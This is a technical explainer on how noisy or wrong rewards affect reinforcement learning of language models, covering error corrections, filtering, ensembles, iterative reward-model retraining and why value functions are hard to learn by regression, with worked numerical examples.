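Training can get stuck on mediocre answers even when the reward has plenty of variance. Shang and colleagues analyse which answers gain probability during training and classify reward errors by their effect on the true reward.

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best answer | Harmful, because the policy may settle on the bad answer |
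| A bad answer that the policy gives more often than the best one scores above average but below the best | Harmful, because training may stall on the bad answer |
| An answer other than the best gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Benign, because the answer's probability generally falls anyway |
| An answer that the policy almost never gives gets a wrong score | Benign, because the answer has almost no influence on the gradient |
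| A mediocre answer that the policy gives more often than the best one gets a low score | Beneficial, because the policy moves towards the best answer sooner |

The fourth row is compatible with the concern of Kwa and colleagues about extremely rare answers, because Shang and colleagues limit rewards to between −1 and 1, so a rare answer cannot have an enormous error. Shang and colleagues' guarantee also weakens as training continues, because the probability of the misjudged answers must shrink exponentially with training time to keep the policy within a given distance of the one that correct rewards would produce.

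In the last row, a wrong reward can be better than the right one. For example, Shang and colleagues simulate a prompt with a best answer worth 1, a mediocre answer worth 0.8, and three bad answers worth −1 each. The policy starts by giving the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre answer 50%, and each bad answer 15%.

With correct rewards the average is 0, so the best answer has an advantage of 1 and the mediocre answer 0.8. But the logit rule multiplies each advantage by the answer's probability, which gives 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best answer and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer's logit therefore rises eight times as fast, and the probability of the best answer falls. As training continues, nearly all of the policy's answers become mediocre. The rewards then hardly vary, and learning almost stops.

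Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1. The average reward drops to −0.9, the best answer's advantage is 1.9, and every other answer has an advantage of −0.1. Only the best answer's logit rises, so the policy moves directly towards it.

The initial reward variance would have predicted the opposite, since it is 0.82 with the correct rewards and 0.19 with the wrong reward. The correct rewards do raise the average true reward faster at first, and the variance collapses only later, as the model shifts toward the mediocre answer. A measurement at the start of training therefore can't detect this kind of stall.

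Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. If its initial probability is p, training with correct rewards takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13), and training with the wrong score takes at most another constant times p^(−1). Because the exponents are so close, the ratio between these bounds grows very slowly as p shrinks. The effect is clearer in the simulations, where the delay is visible even at p = 0.05.

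The proof covers a single prompt, exact gradients and answers that share no features, but a language model's answers do share features. According to Shang and colleagues, if the mediocre and best answers are similar enough, moving towards the mediocre one need not prevent the policy from reaching the best one, and rewarding the mediocre answer may sometimes be necessary to get there. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay becomes longer and may be permanent. Rewarding an answer that gives a nearly complete proof is therefore probably less likely to keep the policy from the best answer than rewarding a short, vague one that earns a fair score for being inoffensive.

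### Partial credit

Developers make the same choice when they decide whether to give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each contained two formatting instructions, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model could learn both, but it did so in only about half of the runs in the setting that Shang and colleagues highlight. In the other half it learned neither, presumably because it produced too few fully correct answers early on. When the model initially followed the two instructions about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

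Initial success rates did not reliably predict which reward would work. For some pairs with very different starting rates, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward failed. Shang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training began with partial credit and then switched to all-or-nothing rewards. When the model almost never gave a fully correct answer at the start, this order worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

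### Predicting harm before training

If some ranking errors are harmless, an accuracy score that ignores them should predict training results better. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware score that counts a test item as correct if the preferred answer scores highest or if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average reward on that prompt. They estimate this average from ten sampled answers, so the score depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

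To test harm-aware accuracy, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, and repeated every run three times. They compared each accuracy measure with the gain in true reward, again treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually ranked the reward models better than standard accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less of the achievable gain.

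Even so, the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, so no single result shows that the measure works for the language model tested. The improvement over standard accuracy did recur with a different dataset, a different model as the ground truth, and win rates judged by a GPT model.

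Giving more weight to test items whose answers the policy was likely to produce did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor of the gain in true reward. Errors on improbable answers are therefore probably not the main reason that accuracy predicts this gain so poorly. The choice of prompts mattered more. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, its correlations with the gain were negative.

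## Correcting or discounting unreliable rewards

Developers who cannot get a better scorer can still change how training uses the scores. They can rescale the scores to offset known error rates, train only on answers whose scores they trust, or give less credit where several reward models disagree. They can also retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Each remedy needs information that ordinary training doesn't need and misses some kind of error.

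### Undoing known error rates

Random flips give an average mark of ρ₊ + J r*. Solving for the true reward r* gives the backward correction,

r̂ = (r − ρ₊) / J.

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. A pass, originally rewarded 1, becomes (1 − 0.1)/0.7 ≈ 1.29, and a failure, originally rewarded 0, becomes (0 − 0.1)/0.7 ≈ −0.14. The corrected reward averages 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

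Dividing a reward by J multiplies its variance by 1/J², which is about 2 at J = 0.7 and 100 at J = 0.1. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, for example, a pass becomes 6 and a failure becomes −4, although the true rewards are 1 and 0. The correction adds no information about which marks are wrong, and the expected gradient also grows by a factor of 1/J, so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same as with the raw marks.

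The correction does even less when one pair of rates covers every prompt and training subtracts a group mean. The subtraction removes ρ₊, leaving only the division by J. Dr. GRPO with corrected rewards is then algebraically identical to Dr. GRPO with raw marks, a KL coefficient of Jβ instead of β, and a learning rate multiplied by 1/J. Adam and similar optimisers largely cancel the overall scale of the gradient, so the main difference is the weaker KL penalty. A weaker penalty can recover accuracy lost to flipped marks, but a developer could get the same effect by lowering β.

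*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* also proposes a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate ρ₋ and avoids the division. It multiplies each answer's gradient by ρ₋ if the answer passes and by ρ₋ − 1 if it fails. With ρ₋ = 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one. The average weight is therefore higher by J for right answers than for wrong ones, and the expected gradient points the same way as it would with correct marks.

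These weights are the observed mark minus 0.8. The forward correction therefore only subtracts a constant baseline, and any other constant would give the same expected gradient. The paper acknowledges this but notes that the constant matters in practice because of clipping, the KL penalty and finite batches. For example, eight failed answers to one prompt contribute nothing in ordinary GRPO, but with the forward correction each gets a weight of −0.8.

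### Why standardisation cancels the correction

GRPO's standardisation cancels both corrections if the error rates are the same for every answer in the group. Each corrected reward then has the form a·r + b, where r is the raw reward and a is positive. Subtracting the group mean removes b, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes a. For example, if only one of four answers passes, the raw rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 standardise to 1.73 for the pass and −0.58 for each failure. The corrected rewards 1.29, −0.14, −0.14 and −0.14 standardise to the same values.

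*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* avoids the problem by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. It subtracts the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group for the backward correction, and nothing further for the forward correction.

El Mansouri and colleagues keep a divisor, but replace it with an estimate of the standard deviation that correct marks would have had. They compute the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the flips added:

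Z = Var(r̂) − [m ρ₋(1 − ρ₋) + (1 − m) ρ₊(1 − ρ₊)] / J²,

where m is the group's mean corrected reward. In a large group with a 25% success rate and the error rates above, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.407, of which flips account for 0.219. The remaining 0.188 is the variance of correct marks, 0.25 × 0.75.

The estimate is much less reliable in small groups. If seven of eight answers pass, Z is −0.09, which is impossible for a variance. El Mansouri and colleagues replace negative values with a small positive floor, so the choice of floor determines how strongly the update penalizes the one failed answer. If only one of the eight passes, its advantage rises from 2.65 in ordinary GRPO to 4.85, even if that pass is a false positive.

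### Results with calibrated rates

El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems to estimate the reward models' error rates. They made half of the reference answers wrong by changing numbers in the mathematics solutions and adding bugs to the programs, then counted the reward models' mistakes. On mathematics, one reward model had a false-positive rate of 0.216 and a false-negative rate of 0.324. The other, AceMath-7B-RM, had rates of 0.020 and 0.392. These rates may not hold during training, since a solution with an altered number may be easier to reject than a mistake the policy makes itself.

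With these rates and Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for all four pairings of two small policies with two reward models. The gains ranged from 2.3 to 6.7 points. Llama-3.2-1B with AceMath-7B-RM gained the most, rising from 52.5% to 59.2%. On code, where the reward model marked 53% of wrong programs as correct, accuracy rose from 9.0% to 10.5% for one policy and from 8.55% to 8.68% for the other.

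When El Mansouri and colleagues flipped correct marks at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with the correction, compared with 59.8% without it and 65.7% with correct marks. They suggest the correction also acts as a regulariser. But corrected marks contain less information than correct ones, so the gain of about 5 points over correct marks may come from ordinary variation between runs.

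In their GRPO experiments, El Mansouri and colleagues also ran the backward correction with ordinary standardisation, where they had shown algebraically that it has no effect. With one reward model, accuracy was 3.7 points lower than without correction, and with the other it was 0.8 points higher. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points, which is within the range of differences between runs that should have been equivalent.

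Even when the flip rates were known, the correction only partly restored accuracy. For Qwen3-4B on the MATH benchmark, it recovered 5.7 of the 12.8 points lost to flips at rates of 0.1 and 0.2.

### Estimating rates through appeals

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* estimates the false-negative rate during training. A rule-based checker marks every answer, and a small language model, TinyV, reviews a random 10% of the rejections. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and TinyV overturns 10 of the rejections it reviews. Multiplying by ten gives about 100 wrongly rejected answers in total, so the estimated false-negative rate is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2. The method then smooths the estimate over successive steps. It assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV's decisions are right.

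The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training with four kinds of reward. "Appeals" means that the overturned rejections count as passes.

| Policy | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
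| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points, but with eight attempts per problem it did slightly worse for two of the four policies.

The source of the gain is unclear. Appeals fix some of the wrong marks directly, but on their own they lowered accuracy for three of the four policies. Adding the forward correction raised accuracy, but that correction amounts to using a constant baseline without standardisation. The change of baseline may therefore have helped more than the estimated error rate did. Running the same method with an arbitrary constant baseline would test this.

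After uncorrected training with rewards randomly flipped at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, fell from 73.9 to 43.9. It stayed at about 74 with either correction or with correct rewards. Slower learning alone would not cause such a fall. However, ordinary GRPO gives a lone false positive on a hard prompt a very large advantage, and leaving out the standardisation limits that advantage.

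Neither correction accounts for errors that depend on an answer's content. If a checker always accepts a particular wrong answer, the backward correction gives that answer a reward of 1.29, the same as a correct answer. The corrections also cannot change which of two answers to the same prompt gets the higher reward. This helps explain why the forward correction did not consistently improve results in Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong labels, even when they supplied the measured error rate.

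### Filtering out doubtful scores

A reward model's score can be more reliable for some answers than for others. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval and compared the reward model's scores with the answers' test results. The results were more predictable for answers with very high or very low scores than for answers with middling scores.

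Their method, PF-PPO, samples several answers to each prompt, ranks them by reward, and runs PPO on a selection of them. To choose the selection rule, Zhang and colleagues grouped answers with similar rewards and measured how well a straight line predicted each group's average correctness from its average reward. The table shows R², the share of variation the line explains, for answers from the policy before reinforcement learning.

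| Selection rule | Answers used in training | R² |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | All | 0.886 |
| Best-of-N | Only the highest-scoring | 0.454 |
| Best-random | The highest-scoring half the time, otherwise a random one of the rest | 0.922 |
| Best-worst | The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring equally often | 0.952 |

A higher R² doesn't show that the remaining scores have smaller errors. In the earlier example, true rewards and errors are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. The errors are equally large at every score, but R² for individual answers rises from 0.50 with no filter to 0.64 when only the best and worst of five are kept, and falls to 0.31 when only the best is kept. Picking extremes spreads the scores out, so errors of the same size lower R² less. A wider spread may well help training too, so the method could work even if middling scores are no less reliable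 than others.

Zhang and colleagues report improvements of 7.9% on HumanEval and 0.7% on MBPP, both sets of Python problems, and 10.0% on 160 competition problems that they collected from LeetCode. They also report gains on two Chinese sets of primary-school mathematics problems. One drawback of the method is that training uses compute to generate and score answers that it then discards. Another is that the update treats the selected answers as if the policy had produced them in those proportions, so it no longer follows the exact policy gradient.

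PF-PPO doesn't need error rates, but choosing a rule by R² requires true scores for a sample of answers. Its blind spot is the confident mistake. If a bad answer gets the highest score in its group, best-of-N always trains on it, and the other two rules do so half the time. Over-optimisation produces exactly this kind of error. (A value model can also filter noise, by smoothing rewards across many answers, as a later section explains.)

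### Ensembles and worst-case rewards

Comparing scores from several reward models can reveal uncertainty that a single score cannot. If five models trained in slightly different ways give an answer similar scores, randomness in training probably had little effect on the scores. If the scores differ widely, at least some of them are wrong. Banerjee and Gopalan used this disagreement to strengthen the KL penalty. A more direct approach is to use each answer's lowest score as its reward.

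Suppose five reward models all score a familiar answer at 1.0 but score an unfamiliar one at 3.0, 2.5, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. The unfamiliar answer has the higher average, 1.3 to 1.0, but the lower minimum, −0.5 to 1.0. Using the minimum as the reward therefore discourages the policy from moving towards answers that only some of the models score highly.

Relying on the minimum alone can make training too cautious. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, combine two objectives:

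λ × (objective with the nominal reward) + (1 − λ) × (objective with the worst-case reward).

Yan and colleagues use an ensemble of five output heads on one shared network, and each head predicts a mean score and a standard deviation. The nominal reward is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation. Bradley-Terry training would allow each head a different offset, so the minimum score across heads might only identify the head with the lowest offset. They therefore finish the training with a squared-error loss that puts the heads on a common scale.

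They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO at six values of λ and tested it on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. After 200 steps, average accuracy was 0.99% higher at λ = 0.4 and 1.40% higher at λ = 0.6 than with the nominal reward alone. After 800 steps, the leads were 2.42% and 2.03%. One would expect the leads to grow if the nominal reward were leading to over-optimisation.

Yan and colleagues also compared the minimum score with the maximum. The minimum gave better results on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and training with the maximum gradually made the policy worse. They suggest that underrating an answer does less harm than overrating one because most prompts have several good answers. If one is underrated, the policy can still learn another, but training keeps raising the probability of an overrated bad answer.

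A further test replaced every head's score with random noise. Accuracy fell less when training used the minimum of the five scores, but this is weak evidence that caution itself helps, because taking the minimum also adds less noise. The minimum of five standard normal draws has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1 for a single draw. Their average would have a standard deviation of 0.45. With real scores, averaging the heads did worse than taking the minimum and better than taking the maximum.

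An ensemble needs computing power for more models or heads, but no error rates or extra labels. It cannot detect errors that its members share. If each member's error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five members lowers the standard deviation only to 0.92. Adding more members can never lower it below 0.89. The members' disagreement would also understate their errors, so the worst-case score would look safer than it is.

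Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors, and heads on one network are even more likely to. If annotators favoured long answers, all five heads may overrate them, so even the lowest of their scores may be too high. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Yan and colleagues propose adding models trained on different data, which should make the errors less alike.

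### Retraining the reward model

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. Iterative RLHF addresses this by collecting new comparisons of the policy's current answers, retraining the reward model, and continuing to train the policy. It can correct errors that all members of a fixed ensemble would share, because it brings in new judgements.

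It also creates a feedback loop, since the policy now determines the reward model's training data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop. Let F be the policy's objective, θ the policy's weights and φ the reward model's weights. Because retraining makes φ depend on θ, the full derivative is

dF/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂φ)(dφ/dθ).

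Ordinary training follows only the first term, as if the reward model were fixed. The second term, which the paper calls parameter steering, accounts for how the policy's answers will change the next reward model. The paper argues that without this term, the policy can keep exploiting the reward model's errors while generating data that reinforces them. It calls this failure alignment collapse.

Computing the steering term exactly is impractical for large models. Gauthier and colleagues approximate it by asking how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. For a reward model trained with squared error, the approximation is

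−(r − r*) ‖∇r‖²,

where ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to φ. The term lowers the reward of overrated answers and raises that of underrated ones, with the largest changes where retraining would move the score most. This differs in an important way from the exact term, which favours any answer that would make the next reward model score the policy's answers more highly, whether or not they deserve it.

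The approximation still contains the true reward r*, which is unknown. A second version, called lookahead, estimates the error from the reward model's last two checkpoints. If retraining lowered an answer's score from 2.0 to 1.6, the answer was probably overrated, so the method lowers its reward further.

In a small simulation with a known true reward, ordinary iterative training first approached the best policy and then drifted away, while training with the steering term reached it. The reward model was a tiny network that kept only the 50 most recent samples. This collapse was especially likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward. A larger network improved ordinary training substantially, so retraining does not inevitably cause collapse.

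Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt, the reward model chose one, and the policy trained on it. A frozen language model stood in for the human annotators. The trained policies then answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and another language model compared their answers.

The version that used the annotator model's preferences to compute the correction won 63.2% of the decided comparisons against ordinary iterative training. It had an unusual advantage because it used the source of the true labels when choosing answers. The lookahead version, which did not, won 54.6%, with 374 ties. The one-sided p-value was 0.029, which would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test. These comparisons don't show whether ordinary iterative training made the policy worse than it was at the start.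 Only the reward model's last layer changed during retraining, which may have limited how well new labels could correct it.

Retraining needs a steady supply of new labels, and the retrained reward model can only be as accurate as those labels. The lookahead correction has the same limit, since it detects an error only when new labels have started to correct that error. If annotators prefer padded answers, every round of retraining trains the reward model to prefer them too.

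## Why value functions are hard to learn by regression

Even if every reward were correct, PPO would still rely on a value model's predictions to divide the credit for an answer among its tokens. Developers usually fit that model by regression, which is difficult for several reasons.

### The objective and its targets

Write V_φ(s_t) for the prediction at token t, where φ stands for the value model's weights. Value regression minimises the average over all tokens of

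(V_φ(s_t) − target)².

The simplest regression target for a value function is the observed return G_t, the total reward from token t to the end of the answer. If the only reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty, the return equals that reward at every token. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that every partial version of an answer then gets the same target, although the chance of success may change greatly as the answer is written.

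Averaged over all the ways the policy might continue from a state s, the squared error splits in two:

E[(V_φ(s) − G)² | s] = (V_φ(s) − V(s))² + Var(G | s).

Only the first part depends on the prediction, and it is smallest when the prediction equals the true value V(s), so the observed return is an unbiased target. The second part is noise that no value model can remove. It equals p(1 − p) for a state with success probability p, which is 0.25 when p is one half.

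A bootstrapped target, r_t + γ V_φ(s_{t+1}), replaces the rest of the observed return with the value model's own prediction one token later. Suppose a state has a success probability of 0.5, and the next token moves it to 0.45 or 0.55 with equal chance. If the later predictions are right, the bootstrapped target has a variance of 0.0025, a hundredth of the variance of the observed return. But if the later predictions are 0.1 too high, the target averages 0.6, and more data brings the value model closer to 0.6 instead of 0.5.

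Adding V_φ(s_t) to the advantage from generalised advantage estimation gives a value target that ranges from the one-step bootstrapped target at λ = 0 to the observed return at λ = 1. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for values of λ in between, the final reward has less weight in a token's target the further the token is from the end of the answer, as it does in the advantage estimate. At λ = 0.95, the targets for early tokens in a long answer therefore consist almost entirely of the value model's own predictions.

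### How weak the signal is

Suppose half of the partly written answers to a prompt have a success probability of 0.45 and the other half 0.55. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25, while the true values have a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025. A perfect value model therefore explains 1% of the variance in the outcomes. Its mean squared error is 0.2475, compared with 0.25 for a constant prediction of 0.5.

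Regression has to detect that 1% among the noise. For the difference between 0.45 and 0.55 to be two standard errors, we would need about 200 outcomes from each kind of state. Long answers don't make this easier, because the 1,000 training examples from a 1,000-token answer all share one outcome. And since the policy rarely writes the same long passage twice, the value model has to pool outcomes from different passages and learn from what those passages have in common.

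A good overall fit can hide this weakness. Zhu and colleagues assess value models by explained variance,

1 − Var(G − V_φ) / Var(G),

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant. Suppose the policy solves half of the prompts 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, and the success probability within each answer still varies by 0.05 either way. A perfect value model then has an explained variance of 0.65. A model that recognises easy and hard prompts and ignores everything the policy writes reaches 0.64.

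Such a model is a good baseline, but it cannot distinguish a sound step from a mistake. At λ = 1, the advantages of two neighbouring tokens differ by exactly the change in predicted value between them. At lower λ, the changes in prediction also affect the direction of the expected gradient. Token-level credit therefore depends on these changes, which are the part of the value function with the weakest signal. Wang and colleagues found that a standard value model predicted the direction of these changes about as well as chance.

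### How bootstrapping can diverge

Bootstrapped targets also bring a risk that ordinary regression does not have. Suppose a value model has a single weight w and predicts w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. State 1 always leads to state 2, and every reward is zero, so the true values are zero and w = 0 predicts them exactly.

An update on state 1 moves its prediction towards γ · 2w:

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w,

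where α is the learning rate. Hanna, in university lecture slides, starts the example at w = 10 with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, which makes the factor 1.098. The predictions are 10 and 20, so state 1 looks undervalued by 9.8 and the update raises w to 10.98. But this also raises the prediction for state 2, to 21.96. State 1 now looks undervalued by 10.76, more than before. After 100 updates on state 1 alone, w is about 115,000. A smaller learning rate slows the growth without stopping it.

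The update differs from true gradient descent because it accounts for how w affects the prediction for state 1 but treats the target as fixed, although the target also depends on w. Researchers call this a semi-gradient. Following the full gradient of the squared error (2γw − w)² would shrink w towards zero. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes such divergence to the same cause. Bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise a fixed objective, and because they build their targets from their own estimates, those estimates can drive their own growth.

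*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) completes the example by having state 2 lead back to itself forever. An update on state 2 then lowers w only slightly, because the target of 1.98w is close to the prediction of 2w. With the same settings, it multiplies w by 0.996. If training updates the two states equally often, w still grows by about 4.7% per update on average, and it grows whenever state 1 receives more than about 4% of the updates. A policy run in this environment would leave state 1 after one step and never return, so its own data would consist almost entirely of state 2, and w would shrink.

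Three conditions together make this failure possible, and reinforcement-learning researchers call them the deadly triad:

- Function approximation: states share weights, so changing one prediction changes others.
- Bootstrapping: the targets contain the model's own predictions.
- Off-policy training: the states in the data come up at different rates than they would under the policy whose value the model is learning.

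Removing any one of the three stops the runaway growth in the example. In the last row of the table, state 2 ends the episode with a reward of zero, and training updates both states on every visit.

| Version of the example | After one round from predictions of 10 and 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 10.98 and 21.96 | Grows without limit |
| A separate table entry for each state | 10.98 and 20 | State 1 settles at 19.8 |
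| Observed returns as targets | 9 and 18 | Both reach 0 |
| Updates on both states, as the policy visits them | 6.98 and 13.96 | Both reach 0 |

The separate table entries stop the growth but leave the predictions wrong, because the data never include an update on state 2.

Value estimates can diverge even when the model is small and can represent the true values exactly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a counterexample that Baird published in 1995, in which a linear model with eight weights diverges on a problem with seven states. It diverges even when the updates use exact averages instead of samples. Deep Q-learning, the method behind early successes on Atari video games, meets all three conditions, according to the same book. Meeting them does not make divergence certain, though. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) observes that many deep methods combine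 all three and still learn.

### Moving targets and lost capacity

The value function describes a particular policy, so it changes whenever the policy does. Each update to the value model also changes bootstrapped targets, because they include the model's own predictions. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) describes how deep Q-learning slows this second kind of change by computing targets with a separate copy of the network that changes only gradually. Using this copy does not prevent the value function from changing with the policy.

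Suppose training has raised the success rate on a prompt from 0.3 to 0.6, but the value model has lagged behind and its predictions are still 0.3 too low at every token. At λ = 1, every token's advantage is 0.3 too high, which adds noise but no bias. At λ = 0.95, the error cancels at every token except the last, because the predictions before and after each earlier token are equally low. At the last token, the actual reward replaces the next prediction, so the error remains. This makes the advantage of a token with k tokens after it too high by 0.3 × 0.95^k, which is 0.18 when k is ten and 0.002 when k is a hundred. Tokens that bring the end of the answer closer therefore get a larger advantage, and the policy learns to stop sooner even if shorter answers are no better. If the predictions were too high instead, the policy would learn to keep writing.

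Yuan and colleagues describe a similar bias at the start of training. Developers often initialize the value model from a reward model, since both turn text into a number. But a reward model learns to score finished answers, and it tends to score unfinished ones lower the less complete they are. As a value model, it therefore predicts values that rise along the answer even when the chance of success stays the same. If each token raises the prediction by 0.001, then at λ = 0.95 the advantage estimate for a token far from the end is too high by about 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02. The error is smaller for tokens near the end, because fewer increases follow them. Yuan and colleagues link this pattern to a sudden drop in the length of the policy's answers.

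Training on a long sequence of targets can also reduce a network's ability to fit new ones, which Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) call capacity loss. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, they trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with targets computed by a randomly initialised network. After a fixed amount of training, they replaced the targets with those of a new random network and continued from the same weights, 30 times in all. The later targets were no harder than the earlier ones, but the networks fitted them less and less well.

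The effect was strongest in small networks, but networks with about a million weights, or a thousand per image, benefited from their earlier training. To see which case applies in practice, Lyle and colleagues measured how well saved copies of three Atari-playing agents, taken from different points in training, could each fit new random targets in 50,000 steps. In most games, the later copies did modestly worse.

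They also measured how many independent directions the network's features used, which indicates how easily the last layer alone could assign different values to different states. This number fell sharply in some games where rewards are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge. With almost no reward to predict, a network can fit its targets by producing nearly the same features for every state, which makes it harder for the network to distinguish states once a reward appears. Among the games that one agent played below human level, it scored less than half the average human score in those where it had few independent features. A penalty that kept some of the network's outputs close to their initial values improved results in several games with rare rewards, which supports the idea that the loss of capacity was limiting the agents' performance.

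### Scale, outliers and overestimation

Squared error is sensitive to extreme rewards because each example pulls the prediction in proportion to its error. If 99 answers score 1 and one scores 50, the best constant prediction is 1.49, and the outlier accounts for 99% of the remaining loss. A reward model that occasionally gives a strange answer a huge score can therefore distort the predictions for ordinary answers that share features with the strange one.

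The scale of the rewards also matters. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the size of the gradient, so if the rewards are multiplied by ten, a newly initialised value model's predictions must move ten times as far with steps of the same size. A learning rate that suits one reward model may therefore be wrong for another that ranks answers identically.

Farebrother and colleagues point out that minimising squared error amounts to assuming normally distributed targets with the same variance in every state. Right-or-wrong marks violate this assumption. Their variance is 0.25 in a state with even odds of success but 0.01 in one with a 99% chance. Squared error gives a prediction error of 0.05 the same weight in both states. Cross-entropy losses, which a later section covers, treat the prediction as a set of probabilities.

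Methods such as deep Q-learning overestimate values because their targets include the highest predicted value among the available actions. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0 and their predictions have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten predictions will average 1.54. Bootstrapping carries this excess back to the previous state, where another maximum can add to it.

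### How one wrong reward spreads

A wrong reward can affect training after the batch in which it occurs, because the value model learns from it. Suppose the policy makes a faulty step in a solution, writes 101 more tokens, and reaches a wrong answer that the checker mistakenly marks correct. The value model predicted 0.3 at every token, and PPO computes advantages with λ = 0.95.

In the first policy update, the last token gets an advantage of +0.7 when it should get −0.3. This error of 1 shrinks for earlier tokens, to 0.36 twenty places before the last token and to less than 0.006 at the faulty step, so almost all of the error at this stage is near the end of the answer.

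The value regression then uses the observed returns as targets, so every state in the answer gets a target of 1 instead of 0. If the regression moves each prediction a tenth of the way to its target, every prediction along that path becomes 0.37 when it should have become 0.27, which is 0.1 too high.

In a later batch, two answers share the same beginning. One repeats the faulty step and the other takes the correct step, and this time the checker marks both correctly. For the faulty step, the value predictions before and after are both 0.1 too high, so the errors nearly cancel. The correct step leads to states whose predictions the checker's earlier mistake did not affect, though in a real network some of the error would spread to them. The prediction before the correct step is 0.1 too high but the predictions after it are not, so the step's estimated advantage is 0.1 too low.

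The comparison between the two steps has therefore shifted by almost 0.1 in favour of the faulty one, although every reward in this batch was correct. This shift is more than seventeen times the error that the faulty step received in the original update. At λ = 1 it would disappear, because the same overestimated starting value would be subtracted from both steps' returns.

If the value model also trains on targets with λ = 0.95, the error spreads to earlier tokens more slowly. At first, the wrong mark mainly raises the predictions near the end of the answer. On later visits, those predictions enter the targets for earlier tokens and raise the predictions there too. The effect of correct marks spreads back just as slowly, so the error takes longer to repair.

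How long the prediction error lasts also depends on whether the reward mistake is isolated or repeated. After an isolated mistake, ten correctly marked visits at the same learning rate would reduce the error from 0.1 to about 0.035. If the checker passes this wrong answer every time, the predictions along the path rise towards 1 and stay there.

When marks flip at random, the differences between states are multiplied by J (Youden's index), as the policy gradient is, while the outcomes stay about as noisy. With the earlier false-positive rate of 0.1 and false-negative rate of 0.2, success probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 become pass rates of 0.415 and 0.485. A perfect value model then explains only 0.5% of the variance instead of 1%, and telling the two kinds of state apart takes about 400 outcomes from each instead of 200.

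### What carries over to language models

Runaway divergence is less of a threat to PPO on language models than the two-state example might suggest. The data are nearly on-policy because the policy wrote the answers recently, though several gradient steps per batch or delays between writing and training can make them slightly stale. Training also normally covers whole answers, so an answer that trains a prediction toward an inflated later value also includes the last token, where the target is the actual reward. The last row of the table above shows this case, with both predictions falling to zero.

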